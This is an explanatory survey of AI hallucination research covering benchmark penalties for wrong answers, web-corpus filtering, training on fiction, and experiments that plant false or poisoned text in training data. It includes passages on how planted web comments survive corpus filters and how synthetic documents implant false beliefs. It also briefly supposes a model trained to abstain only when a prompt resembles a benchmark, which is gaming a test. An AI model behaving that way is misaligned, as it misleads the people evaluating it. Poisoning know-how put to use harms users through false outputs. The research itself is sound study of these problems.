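Kalai and colleagues conclude that new hallucination tests will not be enough while the tests that matter most to developers still reward guessing. Their mathematics is sound, but it shows only that there is a pressure to guess, and they ran no experiment to measure how much of the problem this pressure causes. Claude 3 Haiku declined to answer three quarters of the SimpleQA questions in 2024, when right-or-wrong benchmarks were already the norm, so a developer can evidently train a model to abstain despite them.

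### Confidence targets

Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to tell the model how confident it should be before answering. Let a right answer earn 1 point, "I don't know" earn 0 and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points. Answering then earns on average

$$p - \lambda(1-p),$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence $t$, set $\lambda/(1+\lambda) = t$ and solve for the penalty:

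$$\lambda = \frac{t}{1-t}.$$

The question then includes an instruction to answer only if more than $t$ confident, along with the penalty. For models A and B from the earlier example, the total points would be:

| Target $t$ | Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (right-or-wrong grading) | 0 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 40 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −100 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −400 | 0 |

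The September 2025 version of the paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, which is the penalty for a target of two thirds. Model B scores zero in the last row because exactly 90% of its attempted answers were right.

The same calculation works for PersonQA if the published rates are shares of all questions. With no penalty for wrong answers, o3 beats o1 by 12 points per hundred questions, but with a penalty of 1 it loses, 26 points to 31. They tie at a penalty of about 0.7, which corresponds to a confidence target of 41%. Someone who wants answers only when they are more likely right than wrong should prefer o1, at least on questions like these.

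Some national exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have long penalised wrong answers, and Wei and colleagues had already suggested a penalty for SimpleQA. Kalai and colleagues also proposed stating the target in the question and building it into established benchmarks such as SWE-bench instead of creating more specialised tests. If the target isn't stated, whether a cautious model or a bold one does better depends on the penalty. Stating it means the same model can do best at every target by answering when its chance of being right is above the target $t$ and abstaining when it is below. Testers can check for this by asking the same questions at several targets.

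A model can follow the instruction only if it has a usable estimate of its own confidence. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence as a percentage, the models consistently overstated it. With a target of 75%, such a model would answer too many questions. Developers can also penalize errors during training, which may improve those estimates.

### AA-Omniscience

The most prominent test with a penalty comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out easy and ambiguous ones. Models answer without tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong.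 With $c$ correct, $p$ partly correct and $i$ incorrect answers and $a$ abstentions, the main score is

$$100 \cdot \frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}.$$

The penalty of 1 corresponds to a confidence target of 50%.

Only three of the 36 models tested at launch in November 2025 scored above zero. GPT-5, at high reasoning effort, tied for the highest accuracy at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, which works out to a score of about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus had an accuracy of 36% but the highest score, 4.8, because it gave far fewer wrong answers. A program that always replied "I don't know" would have scored zero and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but note that every model they tested attempted at least 42% of the questions.

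Scores rose quickly. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original questions, at 57%, according to Artificial Analysis. In October 2026 the company launched version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions and leaves out the original ones that had become too easy, so scores on the two versions are not comparable.

The company's results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, showed a different leader for each measure as of November 1, 2026:

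| Measure | Leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% |
| Lowest hallucination rate | Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Net score | Gemini 4 Carbon | 54 |

Claude Fable 5.1 had a net score of 46. Subtracting that from its accuracy shows that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly, which corresponds to a hallucination rate of roughly 70%. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%. Combined with its net score, that implies an accuracy of about 59% and wrong answers on only 5% of the questions. Fable therefore answered more questions correctly, but it also gave more than four times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious of the three. Since its net score was not in the top three, it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

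The choice between Fable and Carbon depends heavily on how much harm an error does. Carbon leads by 8 points at the test's penalty of 1 and would lead by more than 40 at a penalty of 3, though both models might answer differently if the instructions stated the higher penalty.

### Changes to benchmark scoring since 2025

Benchmarks have moved some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, mostly through new tests. Artificial Analysis publishes an Intelligence Index, a widely quoted score that combines several benchmarks. DeepLearning.AI reports in *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks* that version 4.0 of the index dropped three right-or-wrong benchmarks and added others, including AA-Omniscience. One of the three dropped was MMLU-Pro, which was among the ten benchmarks in the survey.

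AA-Omniscience makes up 15% of the index in version 5.0.1, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucination, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. These weights discourage wild guesses, even though accuracy counts for more. For a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results, an extra answer raises the model's index score only if its chance of being right is above roughly 58%.

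HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam, makes up another 10% of the same index and still rewards guessing. Models are prompted to state their confidence, but the score counts only correct answers. Outside the index, Artificial Analysis runs a stricter test of legal work, Harvey LAB-AA, in which a single material hallucination reduces a task's score to zero.

Developers may still ignore scores that make their models look worse. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of Stanford's AI Index, an annual survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". AA-Omniscience has gained more traction, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers it in its section on factuality. AA-Omniscience is also part of a headline index, which gives developers a commercial reason to care about it. But they could train a model to abstain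 when a prompt resembles this test and keep guessing elsewhere.

### Abstention in ordinary use

Users may not want a model that often declines to answer. On SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 declined nearly two thirds of the questions, and only 54% of the answers it gave were right. Those questions are unusually obscure, so it would decline far fewer in everyday use. Kalai and colleagues have no data on how much abstention people would tolerate, but a stated target at least allows for different needs. Someone trying to remember a film title may welcome a guess that is right 30% of the time, but someone checking a drug dose would not.

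A model that isn't sure also has better options than saying "I don't know". It can search the web, although right-or-wrong grading still rewards a guess if the search finds nothing. It can also give a less precise answer. For Kalai's birthday, "sometime in autumn" would have been true and informative. Short-question tests handle such answers badly. For example, SimpleQA's grading instructions count "around 100k" as not attempted when the right answer is 120k, so a useful approximation scores the same as no answer.

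In long text, a model usually abstains by leaving a claim out, which readers can't see. The model also chooses which facts to mention, whereas in a test the questions determine them. A confidence target could in principle apply to each claim, but it would have to be very strict. By the earlier calculation, a 50-claim text needs a target of 0.998 to contain no wrong claims nine times out of ten, and that target means a penalty of 499 points for each wrong claim.

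Wei and colleagues called it an open question whether accuracy on short answers predicts accuracy in long ones. Results for two OpenAI models suggest that it can be a poor guide. On SimpleQA Verified, o3 and GPT-5 had similar shares of correct answers (51.6% and 50.9%) and wrong answers (about 48% and 44%). But in OpenAI's test on ChatGPT traffic, o3's error rate per claim was nearly three times that of GPT-5's thinking version. The models could search the web only in the ChatGPT test, so better use of search may explain much of the difference.

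## Errors and missing context in web text

Some of the false statements these tests count come directly from the training text. People who assemble a web corpus cannot check millions of documents for accuracy, so they select pages by popularity, language and style.

### How developers build a web corpus

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a corpus of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It removed all Wikipedia pages from the corpus, according to *GPT-2*, a documentation page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. GPT-2 therefore learned encyclopedic facts second-hand, from news sites, blogs and other linked pages.

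Most later corpora start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages that goes back to 2007. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies all the documents in two open corpora, DCLM and FineWeb, and 97% of those available for a third, Dolma 3. Software first extracts the text from each page and drops menus and other clutter. Simple rules then remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or full of symbols. One classifier keeps only the pages in English, and another scores each page for quality and discards those below a threshold.

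Few pages get through. Graf and colleagues replaced the reader comments on a sample of pages with text of their own and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters. The rules passed 28.8% of them, the language check passed 40.4% of the remainder, and the quality check passed 47.1% of what was left:

$$0.288 \times 0.404 \times 0.471 \approx 5.5\%.$$

None of these steps tests whether a statement is true. Developers typically train quality classifiers to recognise text that resembles Wikipedia or has educational value, so a well-written false article can score highly. When the pages kept their original comments, 7.2% passed, and Graf and colleagues found no significant difference between the two versions.

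### What audits found

Gehman and colleagues, in *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), examined an open copy of WebText that other researchers had built with the same Reddit rule. They matched each document's web address against reliability ratings for news sites. Among the rated documents that also appeared in OpenAI's original, at least 12%, or 272,000, came from sites of low or mixed reliability. The ratings apply to whole sites, and an unreliable site can publish accurate articles, so this is not a count of false articles. It also leaves out sites with no rating, which make up most of the web.

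*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) audited C4, a corpus that Google researchers had filtered from a single Common Crawl snapshot. A surprising amount of the text came from patents and US military websites. Some of it was machine-translated, so C4 contains errors introduced by translation software.

*Diagnosing our datasets* (2025) comes closer to counting false statements. It estimates how many documents in several corpora support disputed medical claims. These are some of the results for Dolma, a corpus of three trillion tokens:

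| Claim | Share of relevant documents in support | Documents in support |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 |
| Ivermectin treats COVID | 30% | 27,000 |
| Gerson therapy treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 |
| Magnet therapy relieves arthritis | 66% | 330 |

The vaccine claim has by far the most supporters, but they are a minority of those writing about it, probably because so many people have written to refute it. Hardly anyone refutes magnet therapy, so two thirds of the few documents about it are favourable. A model that follows the majority of its training text would therefore reject the vaccine claim but endorse magnet therapy. However, a question written in the style of a wellness blog makes the kind of answer found on such blogs more likely.

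### TruthfulQA

The best-known test for copied errors is *TruthfulQA*, which Lin, Hilton and Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions designed to draw out common misconceptions. For example, when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, a model that has learned the superstition may answer that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones from the same family.

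By contrast, larger models made fewer errors on a test built by Lee and colleagues. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to the kind of knowledge tested, since TruthfulQA covers concepts and their test covers specific facts about people, places and works. Another possible explanation is that larger models learn their training text better, including both the name of a film's director and the superstition about mirrors, so they fabricate less but repeat more of the text's false claims.

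TruthfulQA's creators tried many of the questions on GPT-3 and dropped most of those it got right, so the low scores partly reflect this selection. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (2025) showed that a few simple rules could pick the right option in the multiple-choice version nearly 80% of the time without using the question, and the test's creators have since published a version with two options per question. Newer models may also have been trained on the questions, which have been public for years. Dodge and colleagues had already found examples from other benchmarks in C4.

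Later results suggest that most of the reduction in stated misconceptions comes from post-training. OpenAI wrote in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report that the base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, while the post-trained model did much better. The misconceptions were presumably still in the base model's parameters, and post-training made the model less likely to state them.

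### Experiments that plant false text

To measure how much a given false document changes a model, researchers add false text to the training data and compare the resulting model with one trained without that text. Audits can't measure this because they only show what a corpus contains.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) put medical misinformation into the Pile, a popular open corpus. When false text made up 0.001% of the training data (one million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion), harmful completions rose by 4.8% on prompts designed to elicit them, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. NYU Langone, the hospital system where the team works, reports that standard medical benchmarks failed to detect the affected models. The team also built a checker that compares a model's output with a database of known biomedical relationships. It caught 91.9% of the harmful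 passages, and about one in five of its warnings was a false alarm.

Outsiders could also plant text in a corpus. Graf and colleagues estimate from simulations that someone who tried to comment on every page in a crawl would get text into the final corpus from about 0.13% of the pages (0.15% in the paper's introduction). Most attempts would fail because only 3.4% of pages have reader comments, and only about 4% of the comments actually planted would survive text extraction and filtering. For comparison, Wikipedia accounts for only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived rewriting.

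The effect may be weaker in finished assistants. Graf and colleagues trained small models on data in which 0.1% of all tokens came from text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. The largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 71.5% of test cases, against 52.5% for a clean model. Fine-tuning on ordinary assistant conversations shrank this 19-point gap to less than 3 points, but in the smallest model about 40% of the effect remained. The study tested opinions about brands, though, and false dates or causes might persist more strongly after fine-tuning.

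*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) used real misinformation. Facebook posts from January 2020 stated that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the Australian bushfires. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people over fire-related matters and had charged 24 of them over fires allegedly lit on purpose. The researchers trained copies of a model on the posts, on corrected versions of them or on neutral text, then asked for summaries and briefings about the fires. Most of the prompts did not mention arson.

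| Training text | Answers asserting arson arrests |
|---|---|
| Misleading posts | 15 of 36 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 |

Only 7 of the 15 false answers gave the figure 183. The others gave 133, 18 or 13 arrests, so the model had copied the story but apparently fabricated the number in the same sentence. A search of the training text for "13 people were arrested for arson" would probably find nothing, even though the posts caused the error.

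A further experiment varied the number and the wording separately. When training passages gave the correct figure of 24 but called the charges "arrests for arson", 58% of the answers asserted such arrests. When the passages gave 183 but described the charges correctly, none did. A fact-checker who looks only for the wrong number would therefore miss the wording that led to the false claims of arrests.

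Tian and Rizoiu also taught eight models false capitals, such as Berlin for France, with 1,000 statements for each country. In direct tests, the models then preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. The effect was much smaller when the fact served as a step in a decision. In a guessing game, a fixed program picked a country's capital from eight cities using only the model's answers to seven true-or-false questions. False training increased how often the program picked the false capital by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training.

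The models were hard to correct. Further training that only left out the false statements did not remove the false answers. Training on the true capitals removed them, and the models then preferred the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons. But the program won only 10.8% of its games with these models, slightly less than random picking would achieve, compared with 88.4% with models that had received the same correction without the earlier false training.

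That result comes from one small model, trained on data in which false statements had replaced all the true ones. When the false statements stood beside the true ones, as they do on the web, the program still won 82.7% of its games after correction. The shares of false text were also far higher than in an ordinary corpus. In the bushfire study, the posts made up 1.76% of the training tokens, over a thousand times the share in the medical experiment.

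### Bixonimania

In early 2024 a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania, supposedly caused by blue light from screens. They posted two blog entries and two preprints (papers not yet peer reviewed) about it. In the preprints they thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and in at least one they wrote that the whole paper was made up.

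Chatbots repeated the claim anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*. A peer-reviewed article later cited one of the preprints, giving the disease a more respectable source until the journal retracted the article.

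The earliest chatbot answers about the invented disease probably came from web search, though many accounts blame training data. The first blog entry about the disease appeared in mid-March 2024 and the first preprint on April 26. Collecting a corpus, training a model on it and releasing the model takes months, so a chatbot that described the disease in April had almost certainly found the posts through a web search. Tangermann, in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI*, lists the search engine Perplexity among the systems that repeated the falsehood. In an interview with Feltman, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström traced the falsehood mainly to Common Crawl, but also mentioned that chatbots take in information from the internet in real time.

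Nobody seems to have tested the same models with search turned off. By 2026 the posts were old enough to be in training corpora, so the more recent answers could come from training data or from search. When the journal *Nature* asked ChatGPT about the disease that year, the first answer was that it was probably made up, and the answer a few days later was that it was real. Different search results or random sampling could explain the change.

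In a similar but clearer case, a journalist quoted in Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* published a web page about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship for technology reporters. Leading chatbots repeated the story less than 24 hours later. Although the title refers to training data, that is too fast for training, which suggests the chatbots found the page through search. Taking such a page down can stop a search from finding it, but does not change a model already trained on it.

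### Text without its source

A person reading a satirical article on the web can see which site published it. Text extraction usually discards the page's address and layout, so the article reaches the model in the same form as a news report.

Putting each document's web address back into the training text takes little work and may help a model learn more from useful documents. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.3*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies so that they could calculate how much knowledge each model had stored. They mixed in junk text, made up of biographies that the model would rarely see again. With seven junk tokens for every useful one, a model stored about a twentieth as much of the useful knowledge as it did without the junk. When they put the same marker in front of every useful document, much as a web domain would appear, it stored about half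 as much. They did not tell the model which documents were useful, so it must have learned from the training text that documents with the marker contained facts worth storing.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tried this with real web pages in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, they put the web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document. They left the domain out for the last 10% so that the finished model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way matched the average score of an ordinarily trained model while using 33% less data.

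The label can also steer the model after training. Starting a prompt with an invented domain, factquizmaster.com, improved the model's answers to general-knowledge questions. But replacing the domain names with meaningless codes during training worked about as well, which suggests that the labels help mainly by showing which documents belong together.

Both results are promising, but neither study measured false claims in long generated text. Careful and careless articles on the same site also get the same domain label.

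### Sentences without their subject

Training software also cuts documents into pieces. GPT-2's inputs were sequences of 1,024 tokens, so a long article filled several of them, and only the first contained the article's opening. Lee and colleagues cite this sentence from Wikipedia's article on Barack Obama: "He previously served as a U.S. senator from Illinois from 2005 to 2008". If the cut falls just before this sentence, nothing in the piece identifies "he". The model still learns that such a sentence is likely, and may later write it about another politician. Lee and colleagues suspect that this contributes to errors such as naming the wrong novelist for *The Best of Me*.

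To fix this, they put a topic prefix, the title of the Wikipedia article, before every sentence. The sentence above then follows the words "Barack Obama" wherever the text is split.

They combined this with a change to the training objective. Ordinary training adds up a penalty for each token in a sentence, and the penalty is larger the less probable the model considered that token. The sentence-completion loss counts only the tokens from a pivot $t$ onward:

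$$L = -\sum_{i=t}^{n} \log p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

Setting $t = 1$ gives the ordinary loss. The reasoning is that the start of a sentence rarely makes it false. "Samuel Witwer's father is" can begin a true sentence, and the error comes with "a Lutheran minister". The model still reads the first half but is trained only to predict the second. Lee and colleagues also tried a random pivot and one at the sentence's main verb, but simply using the midpoint worked about as well.

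They gave a base model with 1.3 billion parameters further training on Wikipedia, with and without these changes. The results are for true openings and nucleus sampling at p = 0.9. Diversity is the share of distinct four-word sequences in the output:

| Further training | Named-entity error | Entailment ratio | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 2.9% | 0.88 |
| Wikipedia alone | 52.5% | 2.8% | 0.85 |
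| Wikipedia with topic prefix | 34.4% | 4.2% | 0.84 |
| Wikipedia with prefix and sentence-completion loss | 31.6% | 7.6% | 0.81 |

The prefix produced most of the drop in named-entity error, while the sentence-completion loss did more to raise the entailment ratio. Some of the drop in error may come from staying on topic, since a model that uses only names from the right article scores well even if it connects them wrongly. Runs with a less random sampling rule offer slight support for this. In those runs, the prefix alone cut named-entity error from 42.1% to 27.6%, but the entailment ratio also fell, from 10.1% to 8.7%. Adding the sentence-completion loss raised the ratio to 17.4%. Lee and colleagues did not report results for the loss without the prefix, so its separate effect is unknown.

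The combination also worked on their 530-billion-parameter model, reducing the named-entity error from 33.3% to 18.3%, but diversity dropped from 0.90 to 0.68, a much larger drop than in the smaller model. Developers now usually train on sequences of several thousand tokens or more, so fewer sentences lose their subject and the prefix would probably help less today.

### What cleaner data can and cannot fix

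Further training on Wikipedia alone did not change the named-entity error, even though Wikipedia is far more accurate than the average web page. Adding the prefix to the same sentences reduced the error by 18 points. At least for this kind of error, the model had trouble connecting facts to the right subject, and more accurate text did not help with that.

The experiment leaves open whether filtering is useful, because the model had already trained on both Wikipedia and less reliable text, and a few more passes over Wikipedia could not undo that. A fair test would require removing the unreliable pages before pretraining begins. Filtering should also help most with copied errors, while the named-entity error mostly reflects fabrications and mix-ups. If a corpus contained no pages linking vaccines to autism, a model would have much less reason to assert the link. However, a simple filter on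 the topic would also remove pages that refute the link.

Filters also discard useful text. The filter used to build C4 removed every page containing a word from a list of obscene or offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues found that this removed 42% of the documents most likely to be in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It also disproportionately removed pages about minorities. A model trained on C4 therefore has less text about these groups to learn from. If a discarded page was the only one on its subject, the model has no source for those facts and may fabricate an answer.

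## Novels and story datasets in training

Developers have trained language models on novels since the first GPT. A model can fabricate without any fiction in its training data, but novels seem an obvious additional source of invented people and quotations, because novelists do not present their stories as fact. The few experiments on how much fiction adds to fabrication are indirect.

### Fiction in training corpora

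OpenAI trained the first GPT, released in 2018, only on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels from the self-publishing site Smashwords, many of them romance or fantasy. Roland and So (2026) explain in *Generative AI & Fictionality* that part of BookCorpus's appeal was that it contained whole books with their sentences in order. Later that year, Google trained BERT on BookCorpus and English Wikipedia, with roughly three words of Wikipedia for every word of fiction.

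Later models used far more books. Alex Reisner, writing in *The Atlantic* in 2023, counted about 170,000 in the training data of Meta's LLaMA and found that about a third were fiction. Roland and So overstate this when they call it a "massive preponderance" of fiction. According to Meta's paper on LLaMA, books made up 4.5% of the training mix, so if a third of that was fiction, novels made up about 1.5%. Most of the rest came from web pages, which also include fiction, such as fan fiction and stories posted on forums, but nobody seems to have published a reliable count.

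### What stories reward

Researchers also fine-tune models on smaller story datasets to improve the stories the models write. WritingPrompts pairs about 303,000 stories with the prompts that inspired them, all from a Reddit forum. ROCStories has roughly 98,000 five-sentence stories that crowd workers wrote about everyday events. STORIUM has roughly 6,000 much longer stories from an online game in which players write together.

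Fine-tuning on these stories normally uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, and that objective rewards specific details. Suppose that in a set of crime stories, a surname follows the word "Detective" nine times out of ten, and that 1,000 surnames are equally likely. For simplicity, treat each surname as one token. A model that gives surnames a total probability of 90% pays this penalty when one of them comes next:

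$$-\ln\frac{0.9}{1000} \approx 7.0$$

A model that prefers vaguer wording and gives surnames only 10% pays more:

$$-\ln\frac{0.1}{1000} \approx 9.2$$

A language model can't reliably predict a fictional detective's surname the first time it appears, because the detective exists only in that story. Training still pushes the model towards supplying one. The same applies to dates and quotations.

News reports, like novels, train a model to guess plausible names, because the model must predict a detective's name before it has encountered it, whether the detective is real or fictional. Other documents may also name the real detective, so the model can eventually learn who it is, while a minor character in a novel usually appears in only one book. Fiction therefore adds more examples of a behaviour that factual text already teaches. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) shows mathematically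 that pretraining leads to fabrication even when every training document is true, so fiction cannot be a necessary cause.

### Adding novels to Wikipedia

Fiction could still make fabrication worse. Roland and So trained two versions of BERT that differed only in their training text. They trained one on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and the other on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia plus 500 million words of novels.

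BERT does not continue a text from left to right. It learns to fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides, so Roland and So hid words in passages that neither model had trained on and compared the guesses:

| Training text | Hidden words guessed correctly, Wikipedia | Hidden words guessed correctly, novels |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia only | 65% | 54% |
| Wikipedia and novels | 63% | 66% |

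On the Wikipedia passages, the model trained with novels did worse overall. The five words on which it fell furthest behind included the proper names "Michelle" and "Ronnie". It did better on pronouns such as "she" and "them", and on words such as "could" and "something".

The result for names fits the suspicion about fiction. The surrounding facts often determine which name belongs in an encyclopedia sentence, but almost any name would do in a novel, so a model trained on both might learn to rely less on the facts. However, the model trained with novels also had a quarter less Wikipedia text, which alone could have hurt its predictions of names, since many names appear in only a few articles. Training a third model on just the 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia would have separated the two explanations. The experiment also measured predictions of single hidden words, which is quite different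 from counting false statements in generated text.

Roland and So then had both models generate sentences by repeatedly hiding words and filling them in. The model trained only on Wikipedia wrote that parliamentary elections took place in British India on 17 October and 4 November 1902, and named the Lok Sabha, the lower house of independent India's parliament, which first met in 1952. This is a clear fabrication, with exact dates and a real institution, from a model that had no novels in its training text.

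About half of the sentences from the model trained with novels contained dialogue, and another quarter described what characters thought or did. One reads "he wrapped his other arm around her and let the plane fly without thought". Few readers would take that for a factual claim. These are small samples from an old kind of model, but they suggest that a model can learn the form of a checkable fabrication from encyclopedias and news at least as well as from novels. A fabricated election result needs dates and place names, and romance novels contain fewer of these than encyclopedias and news do.

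### The missing experiment

Lee and colleagues suspected that fiction contributed to the false statement about Samuel Witwer's father. They could not test this because all the models they compared had the same pretraining corpus.

*The Dawn After the Dark* (2024) calls a full study of how pretraining causes hallucination infeasible, because training from scratch costs too much and developers do not disclose enough about their models. It instead compares three existing models, Falcon, Galactica and GPT-NeoX, which were trained on different mixtures of web pages, scientific papers and other text. The models also differed in size, from 20 to 40 billion parameters, and in how their developers had cleaned the data, so a difference in error rates could have several causes.

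*The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) examined how publishers' books and other copyrighted text affect Norwegian-language models. The copyrighted material as a whole improved performance. Fiction had effects of its own, and the study calls for more work on how genres such as fantasy and historical fiction affect sentiment analysis and commonsense reasoning. A model could do badly on either task without inventing anything, so these effects do not show whether training on fiction increases fabrication.

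No published study seems to have varied the share of fiction in pretraining data and then counted factual errors in the model's open-ended text. The claim that fiction causes fabrication is therefore plausible but weakly supported.

Pretraining small models is now cheap enough to test how fiction in the training data affects fabrication. Graf and colleagues pretrained such models to study planted web comments, and researchers could do the same with novels. A fair test would give every model the same factual text, including all the Wikipedia pages, then add fiction for some models and an equal amount of other text for the rest. Researchers could then score the models' biographies claim by claim.

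*FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset of web-style documents about fictional events, with questions and answers about each event. Because the events are invented, a model that can describe them has probably learned them from those documents. The dataset lets researchers study how models learn facts separately from how they memorise exact wording. Researchers testing the effects of training on fiction could also use it to track individual inventions, which could help them distinguish errors copied from the documents from the model's own fabrications.

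Fiction can supply material for errors, as when a model said that *What's Eating Gilbert Grape* was filmed in the fictional town of Endora. A model can make such errors when it doesn't keep what it learned from fiction separate from what it learned about the world.

### Training on text marked as false

A novel usually carries signs that it is fiction, such as a label on the cover or a note that the characters are imaginary. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on whether such signs help during training. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an assistant model from Meta, on false facts, usually one at a time. For each fact, another model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers mixed these documents, which averaged about 500 tokens, with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

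The 24 false facts ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), and another was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. After training, the researchers asked the model open-ended questions about each fact, and a second model judged whether the answers fitted the false version or the true one. When the documents contained no warnings, the model generally adopted the false facts, although it was more likely to abandon the absurd ones when told to scrutinise them.

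The researchers then repeated the training with clear signs that the text was false:

| What the training text included | Effect on the false facts |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying the document was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood | Weakened only the absurd ones |
| The same sentence plus a list of the false parts | Weakened only the absurd ones |
| A statement that the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan" | Weakened only the absurd ones |
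| Documents with an instruction to pretend the facts were true | Blocked the absurd ones, weakened others on a harder test |
| Conversations with an instruction to pretend the facts were true | Blocked all of them |

In the harder test, the researchers showed the model full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely. The conversations had included an instruction saying that the facts were false and that the model should act as if they were true. The researchers removed this instruction before testing, and the model then answered correctly.

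The warnings failed even though the models could understand them. When Slocum and colleagues asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the disclaimer and recognised that the contents were false. The researchers suggest that the instruction to pretend works because it confines the changes to the part of the model that handles role-play, but they did not test this explanation directly.

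Swapping the people and institutions in the documents for famous or invented ones made no difference to how well the model learned the false facts. An invented professor in a novel might therefore affect what a model learns as much as a real one.

These conditions were much harsher than ordinary training on novels. Half of the documents in each run supported the same false claim, while the invented facts in an obscure novel usually appear only in that novel. The model typically began to adopt a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. The experiment also concerns errors copied from training data, so it does not show that labelled fiction makes a model invent new facts.

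It does suggest that developers who fine-tune on story datasets could, as a precaution, place each story in a conversation after a request for fiction instead of training on the bare text. The prompts in WritingPrompts would make this easy. Slocum and colleagues did not try it with stories, and it might protect less well because a request for a story is less explicit than their instruction.

### Telling real things from fictional ones

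Models can tell famous fiction from reality very well when asked. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tested Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They asked whether a thing was real or fictional, began the answer with "It is", and read off the probabilities of the next word. For each thing $e$, they computed

$$p(e) = \frac{P(\text{real})}{P(\text{real}) + P(\text{fictional})}$$

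and averaged it over nine versions of the prompt. Their score, called reality separation, is the average of $p(e)$ for 24 real things minus its average for 24 fictional ones. A score of 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none. They paired each fictional thing with a real one of the same type, so Hogwarts went with Eton College and the Tyrell Corporation, from *Blade Runner*, with Toyota.

Qwen3-8B gave the real things an average of 0.994 and the famous fictional ones 0.002, a separation of 0.992. The separation was 0.938 for 24 things invented for the study that appear in no book or film, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite.

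They then ran the same test on 25 copies of the model, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about a single false fact:

| | Original Qwen3-8B | Average of the 25 fine-tuned copies |
|---|---|---|
| Separation, famous fiction | 0.992 | 0.925 |
| Separation, made-up things | 0.938 | 0.620 |
| Average $p(e)$, famous fiction | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Average $p(e)$, made-up things | 0.008 | 0.343 |

After learning one false fact, the copies were much more likely to accept other things that do not exist, though their confidence in real things did not drop. This is the best evidence so far that false training text can weaken a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones, beyond the particular falsehoods in the text. But those documents presented the false fact as true, which a novel does not do in the same way, so the result applies more to misinformation than to fiction.

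The original model's near-perfect score does not rule out fiction as a cause of fabrication either. Many web pages call Hogwarts fictional, so a model can learn this without learning it from the novels. The test did not include minor characters from self-published romances, who have no such pages. Names like "orrenite" may also look invented, unlike "Dr. Jorge Pérez".

Fiction leaves strong clues in its wording. *The Detection and Understanding of Fictional Discourse* (2024) reports that classifiers using features of the text separated fiction from non-fiction with an F1 score of 0.99 for fan fiction and folk tales and 0.89 for historical fiction. A model could learn the same clues in training, even after software has removed the cover and the web address. Historical novels are the hardest to recognise, and they are also the most likely to mislead because they attribute invented remarks to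 real people.

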